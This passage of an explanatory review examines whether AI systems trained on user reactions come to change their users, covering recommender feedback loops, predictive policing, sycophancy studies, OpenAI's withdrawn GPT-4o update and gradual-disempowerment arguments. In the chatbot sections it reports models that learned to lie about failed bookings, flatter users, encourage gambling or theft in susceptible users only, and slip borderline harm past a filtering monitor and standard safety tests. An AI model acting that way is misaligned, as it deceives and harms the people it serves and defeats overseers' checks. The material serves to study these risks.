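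This experiment would not by itself show that a recommender system has an incentive to change how people see themselves. Making someone dislike their body raises the system's score only if the dislike leads them to watch or click more, and it might instead drive them away. Experiments in which people stop using the feed can't show which happens, because the participants no longer have a feed to watch or click on.

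### A profile that makes itself true

Suppose two recommenders each classify 100 users as outdoorsy, and a survey a year later finds that 80 in each group describe themselves that way. In the first group, the same 80 already saw themselves as outdoorsy when they were classified. In the second, only 60 did, and another 20 came to see themselves that way after a year of adverts for tents and boots. Both recommenders are 80% accurate by the time of the survey, so that figure can't be used to tell a recommender that only detected the trait from one that also helped to produce it.

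The same problem arises with clicks, but self-image lacks the usual independent check, because a researcher would normally ask the person whether a profile is right, and the profile may have changed their answer. The new answer may also be sincere and correct. Someone who starts to think of themselves as outdoorsy, buys hiking boots and goes walking every weekend has become outdoorsy, so a profile that was wrong when the system made it is now right.

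Summers and colleagues found that labels work only on people they roughly fit, which makes it even harder to tell whether a system has changed its users or adapted to them. The people most likely to change are those who already hike occasionally, and their browsing history will support the label. They may reasonably feel that the system detected something about them. Similarly, people who say that TikTok revealed their sexuality may have recognised something that was already there, or the category may have shaped how they interpreted ambiguous feelings, and their viewing history could look the same either way.

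Some traits, unlike sophisticated taste, can be checked against outside evidence. If a feed full of ADHD videos convinces someone that they have ADHD, a clinician can ask whether they had symptoms as a child, before they used the app.

Researchers could still measure the average influence. They would build profiles for a group of new users, then use the profiles to choose recommendations for a random half and ignore the profiles when choosing for the other half. If 80% of the first half and 60% of the second later called themselves outdoorsy, the profile-based recommendations would account for the 20-point difference. The experiment would not identify which individuals had changed, and it would fail for existing users whose profiles already reflect earlier recommendations.

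A profile can also appear to come true when nobody has changed. Researchers at the University of Utah placed adverts that differed by a single word, "responsible" or "irresponsible", and found that the platform was more likely to deliver the negative version to women, with no factual basis. Women who clicked on these adverts then reinforced the association. If a platform showed such an advert to 900 women and 100 men, and 10% of each group clicked, women would account for 90 of the 100 clicks, although they were no more interested than men. Comparing click rates would reveal this mistake, but not a label that people had come to believe. When a recommender is scored on clicks, an interest it produced raises its score as much as one it found, so training on that score does not favour finding interests over producing them.

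## Do chatbots trained on user reactions learn to change their users?

Chatbot developers can record users' reactions and train on them, much as a news site does with clicks. These reactions include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and whether users come back. Training on them makes well-rated answers more likely, whether those answers earned the rating by helping the user or in some other way, such as flattering the user or hiding a failure.

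Only some of those other means count as steering. A chatbot that tells a committed gambler his betting system works has adapted to what he already wants to hear. If it instead talks a hesitant person into gambling, and the thrill of the first bet leads that person to rate it highly, it has steered them, because changing them raised its rating.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to give better answers. Traditionally they pay people to compare answers, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Ordinary users' ratings are free, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that using them adds a risk. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can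 exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so a chatbot can learn to treat different users differently.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what such training does to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round had four steps:

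1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users, for one or two turns each.
2. The model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10, from that user's point of view.
3. The experimenters treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. They train the chatbot on both sets with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question.

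The conversations started from about 128,000 opening situations in four scenarios.

| Scenario | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to keep drinking, gambling or stealing | Supporting the desire | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
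| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, which turns out to be pleasant | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medication from work. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, also became more harmful under the same training.

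The smoking scenario is the clearest case of steering. The user starts out undecided, the chatbot changes what they do, and the result raises its later ratings. In the booking scenario, the chatbot gets a good rating by creating a false belief. The other two scenarios end after a single reply, and the user's desire or opinion was there from the start, so the chatbot only adapted to it. A real person encouraged this way might well drink more, but that could not affect the score. Williams and colleagues call what their models learned "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" better describes deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values.

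Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about slow changes in users. Like the experiments on simulated news readers, they also can't show how real users would respond. The researchers concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for harmful choices to reliably turn out well.

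### Singling out susceptible users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the first scenario into a susceptible group that rewarded encouragement and a second group that rewarded good advice. Notes on each user's background described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

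Being rare does little to protect susceptible users, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they rate good advice 5 and harmful encouragement 9, while other users rate the advice 7 and the encouragement 3. A chatbot that can't tell the two groups apart does best by giving everyone good advice, for an average rating of 6.96. One that can tell them apart averages 7.04 by giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users. This incentive exists however rare those users are, and the average rating barely changes when the chatbot acts on it.

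In a further test, the only difference in the background notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster than when they were described as gullible. In another test, the opening situations were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by talking to them. After training, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

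Such a difference in treatment can help detect selection. A user's liking for red is no reason to encourage their gambling, and the original model rarely encouraged anyone. The behaviour must therefore have come from training on ratings that happened to correlate with the colour. A difference between gullible and independent users would be weaker evidence on its own, because a good adviser might also speak differently to the two groups.

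The diagnostic shows that training selected for users' approval, which a chatbot can get without changing anyone. The chatbot would treat the two groups differently even if its encouragement had no effect on what they did next. A chatbot that treats everyone alike may still be manipulative. In the booking scenario, no user can see the error, so the same lie works on all of them.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and often included plans to deceive users for the users' own benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

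### Safeguards that failed

One safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. The chatbot remained harmful in the therapy scenario even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training material, but it did better on standard safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

Another safeguard was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to put users off booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let this through, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking error. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter removed most of the openly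 harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Finding it requires checking the chatbot's answers in the situations it trained on, which generally only the developer can do.

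### Feedback without retraining

A chatbot can also enter a feedback loop without its developers changing it. Suppose the news site asks a language model to write headlines that get as many clicks as possible, and shows it the click count for each one before it writes the next. If angry headlines get more clicks, the model can write angrier ones, using only the counts it has been shown. If those headlines also make readers prefer angry headlines, the difference in clicks will grow. Testing the model on a single headline would not reveal this loop, and neither would inspecting its training data.

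In a conversation, the user's replies take the place of the click counts. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied one such loop with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. They told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and it gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

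Suppose the user gives that guess a 60% chance and the real rule 40%, and that 10 possible sequences fit the guess while 100 fit the real rule. A rational user who takes 8-10-12 for a random example will consider it ten times as likely under the guess, and so become 94% sure the guess is right. But if the chatbot picked the sequence to fit the guess, it is no evidence for the guess. A random even sequence would have disproved the guess nine times out of ten. Batista and Griffiths prove that evidence chosen this way brings rational users no closer to the truth on average, while making each surer of their guess.

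The experiment had 557 participants. Among those who saw random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to unmodified GPT-5.1. Unmodified GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as versions with sycophantic instructions. The choice of examples apparently matters more than praise, because 11.8% found the rule with a version that praised their thinking. The game shows that a chatbot can influence people, but it provides no evidence about incentives because the chatbot had no score to pursue while it was talking.

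### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

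Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's small A/B tests measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response. OpenAI therefore rewarded approval both in training and when it chose which version to release.

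The ratings' contribution is still unknown, because OpenAI gives no results for the same model trained without them and suggests that several changes acted together. OpenAI also reports no measurements of whether users' beliefs or habits changed. The case is good evidence that a company can select a chatbot for users' approval at the expense of good advice, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was selected for changing users, who may just have enjoyed the flattery.

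In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would discourage flattery that people soon tire of. It would also reward lasting changes in users that make them more satisfied with the chatbot, whether those changes are good or bad for them.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people

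Flattery is common in chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of online forum disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

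The endorsing replies hardened people's views and earned higher ratings, so a developer who trains on ratings has an incentive to make chatbots agree. But, as with X's feed, this doesn't show an incentive to change users, because people may like agreement whether or not it changes their minds. The comparison also had no neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues explain by saying that participants often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

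*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

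That drop in satisfaction could lead to steering. If a chatbot makes users' friends seem less understanding, users may turn to it more, and a developer who rewards the chatbot for frequent use would then also be rewarding it for changing how users see their friends. The experiment couldn't test whether people would use the chatbot more, because participants chatted on a fixed schedule. They also spent no less time with other people than the neutral group did.

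Evidence on whether chatbots improve users' self-image is mixed. Batista and Griffiths describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect after three weeks on how people compared themselves with the average person. The boost to self-image may fade soon after a conversation ends.

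*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that flattery pushes people to extremes. Its 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investments, public policy and sharing money. Before each choice, they said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or didn't. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they didn't. The chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

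Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that the chatbot would push people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. This would also explain why convergence was stronger among people who used AI at least weekly. In the guessing game, by contrast, users could learn nothing from examples that always fitted their guess. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore do more harm where it is the user's only source of evidence, as when someone describes a quarrel and gives the chatbot only their own side.

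When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, opinions converged less, but people still ended up no further apart than with no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, let 500 people try three chatbots and found that 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one to the neutral and challenging ones. But those people were discussing personal problems, and their alternatives were less agreeable than a typical chatbot. Both results would make sense if people like about as much flattery as current models give. If so, training on ratings would keep sycophancy near that level. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

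There is less evidence that chatbots make people dependent. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot use people were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may also seek out chatbots more. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that two randomised trials of longer use found no clear long-term improvement in well-being.

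### Real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at or with Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used a language model to rate each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values.

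Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. About 0.048% of all conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

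In most groups of conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, which is the same kind of loop as in the guessing game. But many of these users may already have held the beliefs, and a single conversation doesn't show what a user believed before it or did after it. The counts are also approximate, because the model that rated the conversations made mistakes.

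Users' ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which a user acted on Claude's words against their own values were rated well below average, often because the user had come to regret it. Whether ratings reward or penalise harm may therefore depend on whether users notice it. This is the closest evidence in real data of an incentive to change users, but it is only a correlation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical answer.

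The share of risky conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise came from a change in the models, in the users, or only in which users left ratings.

Whether training selects for such conversations depends on how developers turn ratings into a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The selected answers were harmful about as often as answers picked at random, so on these artificial prompts the preference model pushed Claude neither towards taking over people's judgement, as raw thumbs-up ratings might, nor away from it.

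## Does deployed AI reshape institutions and surroundings to suit itself?

The claim that the world is coming to suit AI can mean several things. The news site's recommender may change its own surroundings, for example if the stories it promotes come to fill the records it learns from. The site's staff may rearrange things to help it, perhaps by having journalists label every story from a fixed list of topics. Or publishers may learn which words it ranks highly and put them in every headline, until those words no longer predict what readers want. Only a change caused by the recommender's own output can be steering by the system. An editor decides to add the labels, and the publishers' tricks lower the recommender's score.

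### Fitting the world to the machine

Floridi (2013), in *Enveloping the World*, calls rearranging the world around a machine "enveloping". He took the term from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach. A dishwasher, which can't wash up at a sink as a person does, works because its designers built a waterproof box suited to what a simple machine can do.

In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) distinguishes difficult tasks, which take skill (like tying shoelaces), from complex tasks, which take many steps of computation (like chess). He explains that machines handle complexity far better than difficulty, so designers change the surroundings to turn difficult tasks into complex ones. For example, Amazon's robotic shelves work in warehouses designed for robots.

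Shoelaces are a small test of the idea. In 2017 the head of Adidas said no technology existed for threading laces into shoes, and people still did it by hand. A year earlier, Nike had released a shoe that tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and cables. Nike had redesigned the shoe so that no one needed to tie laces, rather than teaching a machine to tie them.

Floridi applied the same reasoning to driverless cars and predicted that they would become commonplace only once people had enveloped the cars' surroundings. A driverless shuttle is plausible at an airport, where the operator controls the roads, but a driverless school bus is much less plausible in a village with snow and no satellite signal. He also accepts that more capable machines need less enveloping. This makes the forecast hard to test, because driverless cars could spread as a result of better roads or better cars.

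Suppose an airport shuttle needs human help on 10% of its trips. That figure could fall to 5% because the software improves, because the airport fences off a lane, or because the operator drops the hardest routes. Only the fence is an example of enveloping, which means changing the surroundings to suit the software. Engineers could measure its effect by running the same software on the same route with and without the fence. Measuring a feed's effect on its readers is much harder, because engineers can't return the readers to how they were before they used it.

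The shuttle didn't build the fence, so the system isn't steering its surroundings here. The fence may still burden other people, such as pedestrians who used to cross that lane. Floridi worried in 2013 that technologies might "force us to adjust to them" because they wouldn't work otherwise.

### Where police patrol, they find crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software learns from those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically how the records can come to match the software's predictions even when crime has not changed.

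Their model is an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model generously assumes that officers find crime at each area's true rate.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the software settles on a random split of patrols rather than an even one. Every split is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%.

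That last result describes the very long run. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, the urn would need roughly 300,000 more before B received two-thirds of the patrols, and one officer would take thousands of years to find that many crimes. The process is much faster if the areas differ more, officers find more crimes and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier district, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

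Reports from residents limit the effect, because residents can report crimes whether or not police are nearby. If these reports count as much as crimes that officers find, Ensign and colleagues' formula eventually gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

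They also propose that the software discard a share of the crimes officers find in each area equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose one area receives 90% of patrols and another 10%, and officers find 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second only because of where they patrolled. The software then discards 90% of the crimes from the first area and 10% from the second, which leaves 9 from each. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program, this brought patrols close to the true ratio on average, though the results remained noisy.

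In this loop, the software influences the records, but whether it has an incentive to do so depends on how the city scores it. If the score measures how well predictions match recorded crime, sending every officer to B makes "all crime is in B" a perfect prediction. If the score also counts unrecorded crime, the same prediction scores badly. Neither case involves selection, because the urn only adds up past crimes and never compares the scores of different policies.

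The evidence comes from models. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) finds that simulated police in Baltimore were spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) explains that confirming a feedback loop between people and an AI system would require data on every stage: what the system recommended, how people responded, and how the system was retrained on their responses. Existing datasets typically record only people's choices.

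As in the radiotherapy example, a medical prediction can change the outcome as well as the record. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, study what happens when the model then learns from that outcome. If it wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die and doctors give only palliative care, any resulting death will look like a correct prediction when the model is retrained. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 hospital records by relabelling survivors as deaths whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctors trusted it. As they kept updating the model, it raised more false alarms, but a standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk stayed stable. False alarms rose less when the simulated doctors were more sceptical. The simulation is a worst case because it assumes that a patient dies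 whenever doctors trust a false prediction of death.

### When others adapt against the system

Software that learns from crime records or deaths can make self-confirming predictions. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, expect the opposite when a capable system exploits patterns in how others behave, because people, institutions and other software will change their behaviour in response. They call most AI development "solipsistic" because developers treat the world as something that doesn't react, training models on fixed data and testing them on fixed benchmarks.

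In one scenario, competing AI booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' software responds by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

For example, suppose that in past data users get a table 60% of the time, and each phantom booking raises this by 5 percentage points. An agent that makes four phantom bookings should then succeed 80% of the time. But if restaurants respond to each one by overbooking enough to lower the success rate by 8 points, each phantom booking lowers the rate by 3 points overall, and the agent succeeds 48% of the time.

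Trivedi and colleagues call such a policy self-undermining. If J_train is its score on past data and J_deploy its score in use, the formal condition is

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0.

This means the adjustment that most improves the score on past data lowers it in use. They prove that this happens if others respond in their own best interest, their responses change smoothly, and those responses harm the system more than the adjustment directly helps it. If restaurants' responses lowered the agent's score by only 2 points per phantom booking, each booking would still add 3 points overall, and the policy would not undermine itself.

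The proof assumes that the responses are harmful, so it doesn't show that systems usually defeat themselves. Whether the responses are harmful depends largely on whether people benefit from being hard to predict. A student trying to get past a plagiarism detector does, but someone reading a news feed generally doesn't. In the coin example, feedback could make readers either easier or harder to predict.

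Trivedi and colleagues' real examples also give their argument mixed support. Plagiarism detection fits it well, because detectors now try to identify AI-written text, students look for ways around them, and universities keep revising their rules. Other examples fit less well. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, which makes them more dependent on it. Writers who see suggested phrases tend to use them, so their writing becomes more like what the software predicts. Trivedi and colleagues count both as signs of self-undermining, because the software has changed its users' abilities. But neither change obviously lowers the software's score, and writers' use of suggested phrases probably raises it. Pricing programs that learn from each other can likewise settle on high prices, which benefits the firms that use them.

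Trivedi and colleagues think developers can't, in general, avoid the problem by predicting how others will respond, because a new system creates situations that no past data contain and because people also respond to being predicted. This claim seems too strong for firms that can run experiments, as Google did with its adverts. But a trial on a few users won't reveal responses that begin only at full scale, such as restaurants changing their software because of large numbers of phantom bookings.

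Defeating an AI system may not restore the surroundings it changed. Platforms have responded to large numbers of AI-generated posts, some written to evade their filters, by adding language models to their detection systems. Each side's advantage may be brief, but both now use more AI.

### Many systems and no plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that changes like these could add up to a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI system seeks power. (David Krueger, a co-author, also led the 2020 work on auto-induced shifts.) They think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but perhaps more because of something less visible, which is that these institutions need people's labour and cooperation. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers has good reason to provide schools and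 rights, and that reason weakens if AI does the work instead.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Organisations that delegate more to AI outcompete those that keep people in charge | Indirect. YouTube's AI agents run far more experiments than its engineers did, but this doesn't show that firms with closer human oversight lose |
| Organisations rearrange their work and rules around AI | Documented in particular places, such as warehouses and online moderation |
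| The economy needs people less | Not visible in the long-run figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, in which labour's share of US output stays near 60% for over a century |
| Institutions that need people less also serve them less | A historical argument about why states extended education and political rights, with no test involving AI |
| Culture and preferences shift towards what AI handles well | A few small examples |
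| The changes reinforce one another until people can't reverse them | Conjecture |

Institutions can change to suit AI without any AI system aiming for it, because competition selects among organisations. If a firm has people check every AI decision and its rival doesn't, the rival is faster and cheaper, and the careful firm has to copy it or lose customers. Expectations can have a similar effect before AI is good enough to do the work. If people expect AI to take over accounting, they will train for something else and firms will spend less on training accountants, so there will be fewer human accountants to hire. Each of these decisions may be sensible for whoever makes it.

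In the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while a growing share of the economy serves AI operations they don't direct. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

The cultural step comes closest to changing what people want. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems also create, choose and pass on ideas, those that are easy for AI to reproduce may spread whether or not they are good for people. The main example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered later models' training data. A short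 prompt can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Sydney is good evidence that one AI system's output can reach others through human culture. But people spread the story themselves, so it is weak evidence that AI is taking over the selection of what spreads. Kulveit and colleagues agree that Sydney did little harm.

### Could people and AI lock in each other's beliefs?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to people, who then hold them more firmly, and that the models then learn those beliefs again. A belief is locked in when it stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

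In one version of a formal model, 100 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, and N the number of participants, including the AI. Each trip around the loop multiplies the group's existing confidence by

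(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is above 1, confidence from repetition grows exponentially, while new measurements add to confidence only at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost certainly fail to reach the truth in this case and almost certainly succeed otherwise. In simulations, every run settled on a false value when the number was 1.1, while runs at 0.9 moved towards the truth.

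With 100 people, lock-in follows if both weights are above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition. But this assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI averaged it instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the number would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human data, could move beliefs back towards the truth.

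They also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents discussed questions from an online debating forum, such as how people should remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On the Ginsburg question, the agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all held similar views. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but because the experimenters told the agents how much to trust the authority, it doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot as much.

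The most direct evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower, although in some cases diversity increased over time. The timing suggests that the new models affected what people typed. But people may have typed different things because the new models were better at certain tasks, not because their beliefs had changed.

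Even if the hypothesis is right, lock-in isn't necessarily steering. The formal model doesn't include a score for the AI system, so it describes influence without an incentive. The system would have an incentive to cause lock-in only if narrower beliefs improved its score, for example by making users easier to predict.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' extend current trends and leave out how people would respond. In Jedlička's reading, the feedback loops in these accounts only make the danger worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History suggests that people also organise against technologies, disagree about what they mean and change how they develop. A trend towards control by AI could stall, reverse or differ between countries.

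The objection still carries a warning, because Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before such AI exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say much more about pressures towards AI than about resistance to it. But they do expect people to resist by trying to protect their economic position through politics and culture, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence both. They also give expectations a role, as in the accounting example.

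The disagreement is mostly about whether resistance would be stronger than competition. Some resistance works, since companies responded to Sydney and now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent similar behaviour. But removing an unpleasant persona probably does little harm to a company's business, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with cases where resisting means losing business to a rival. A better test would be to follow competing firms that keep different amounts of human oversight and see whether those with more oversight lose customers or abandon it.

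## Which changes to a person are acceptable, and who decides?

Knowing how much a system changes people would not show whether the changes are good. A teacher who explains fractions and a salesman who hides a car's faults both change what someone believes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises and earns a reward when students learn. The program has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't change them. A news site that never changed its readers' beliefs would also serve them badly.

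Banning all influence would rule out most useful systems, and so would requiring systems to keep people as they are. As Krueger and colleagues pointed out, removing a system's incentive to change preferences doesn't require giving it an incentive to preserve them. Suppose a strong article on nuclear power might change a reader's mind. A recommender with an incentive to preserve opinions would hide the article, while one with no incentive either way would show it if the reader was likely to find it interesting.

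### When the judge changes too

Designers usually train a system on a single reward function, which scores each action the system might take. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the person whose preferences define the reward can change. In their model, θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything about them that affects how they rate an action, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. A person in state θ gives the rating R_θ(s, a, s′) to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. Actions can change the person as well as the world, so the model also includes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each combination of new world state and cognitive state. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the ratings of every θ the person could reach.

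Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The original Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. The converted Bob rates doing nothing at −100 and a conspiracy theory at 100. Over three recommendations, the totals are:

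| What the system does | Rated by the original Bob | Rated by the converted Bob | Each step rated by Bob as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories every time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

The two Bobs rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. A recommender trained on clicks by reinforcement learning maximises the last column, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy theory, but his later enthusiasm outweighs that. With only two recommendations, doing nothing would score 20 and recommending conspiracy theories would score 0.

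Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible reward functions and a change between them that can't be undone. A system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change the person if it can then earn a higher average reward per step than it ever could without changing them.

### Whose preferences should count?

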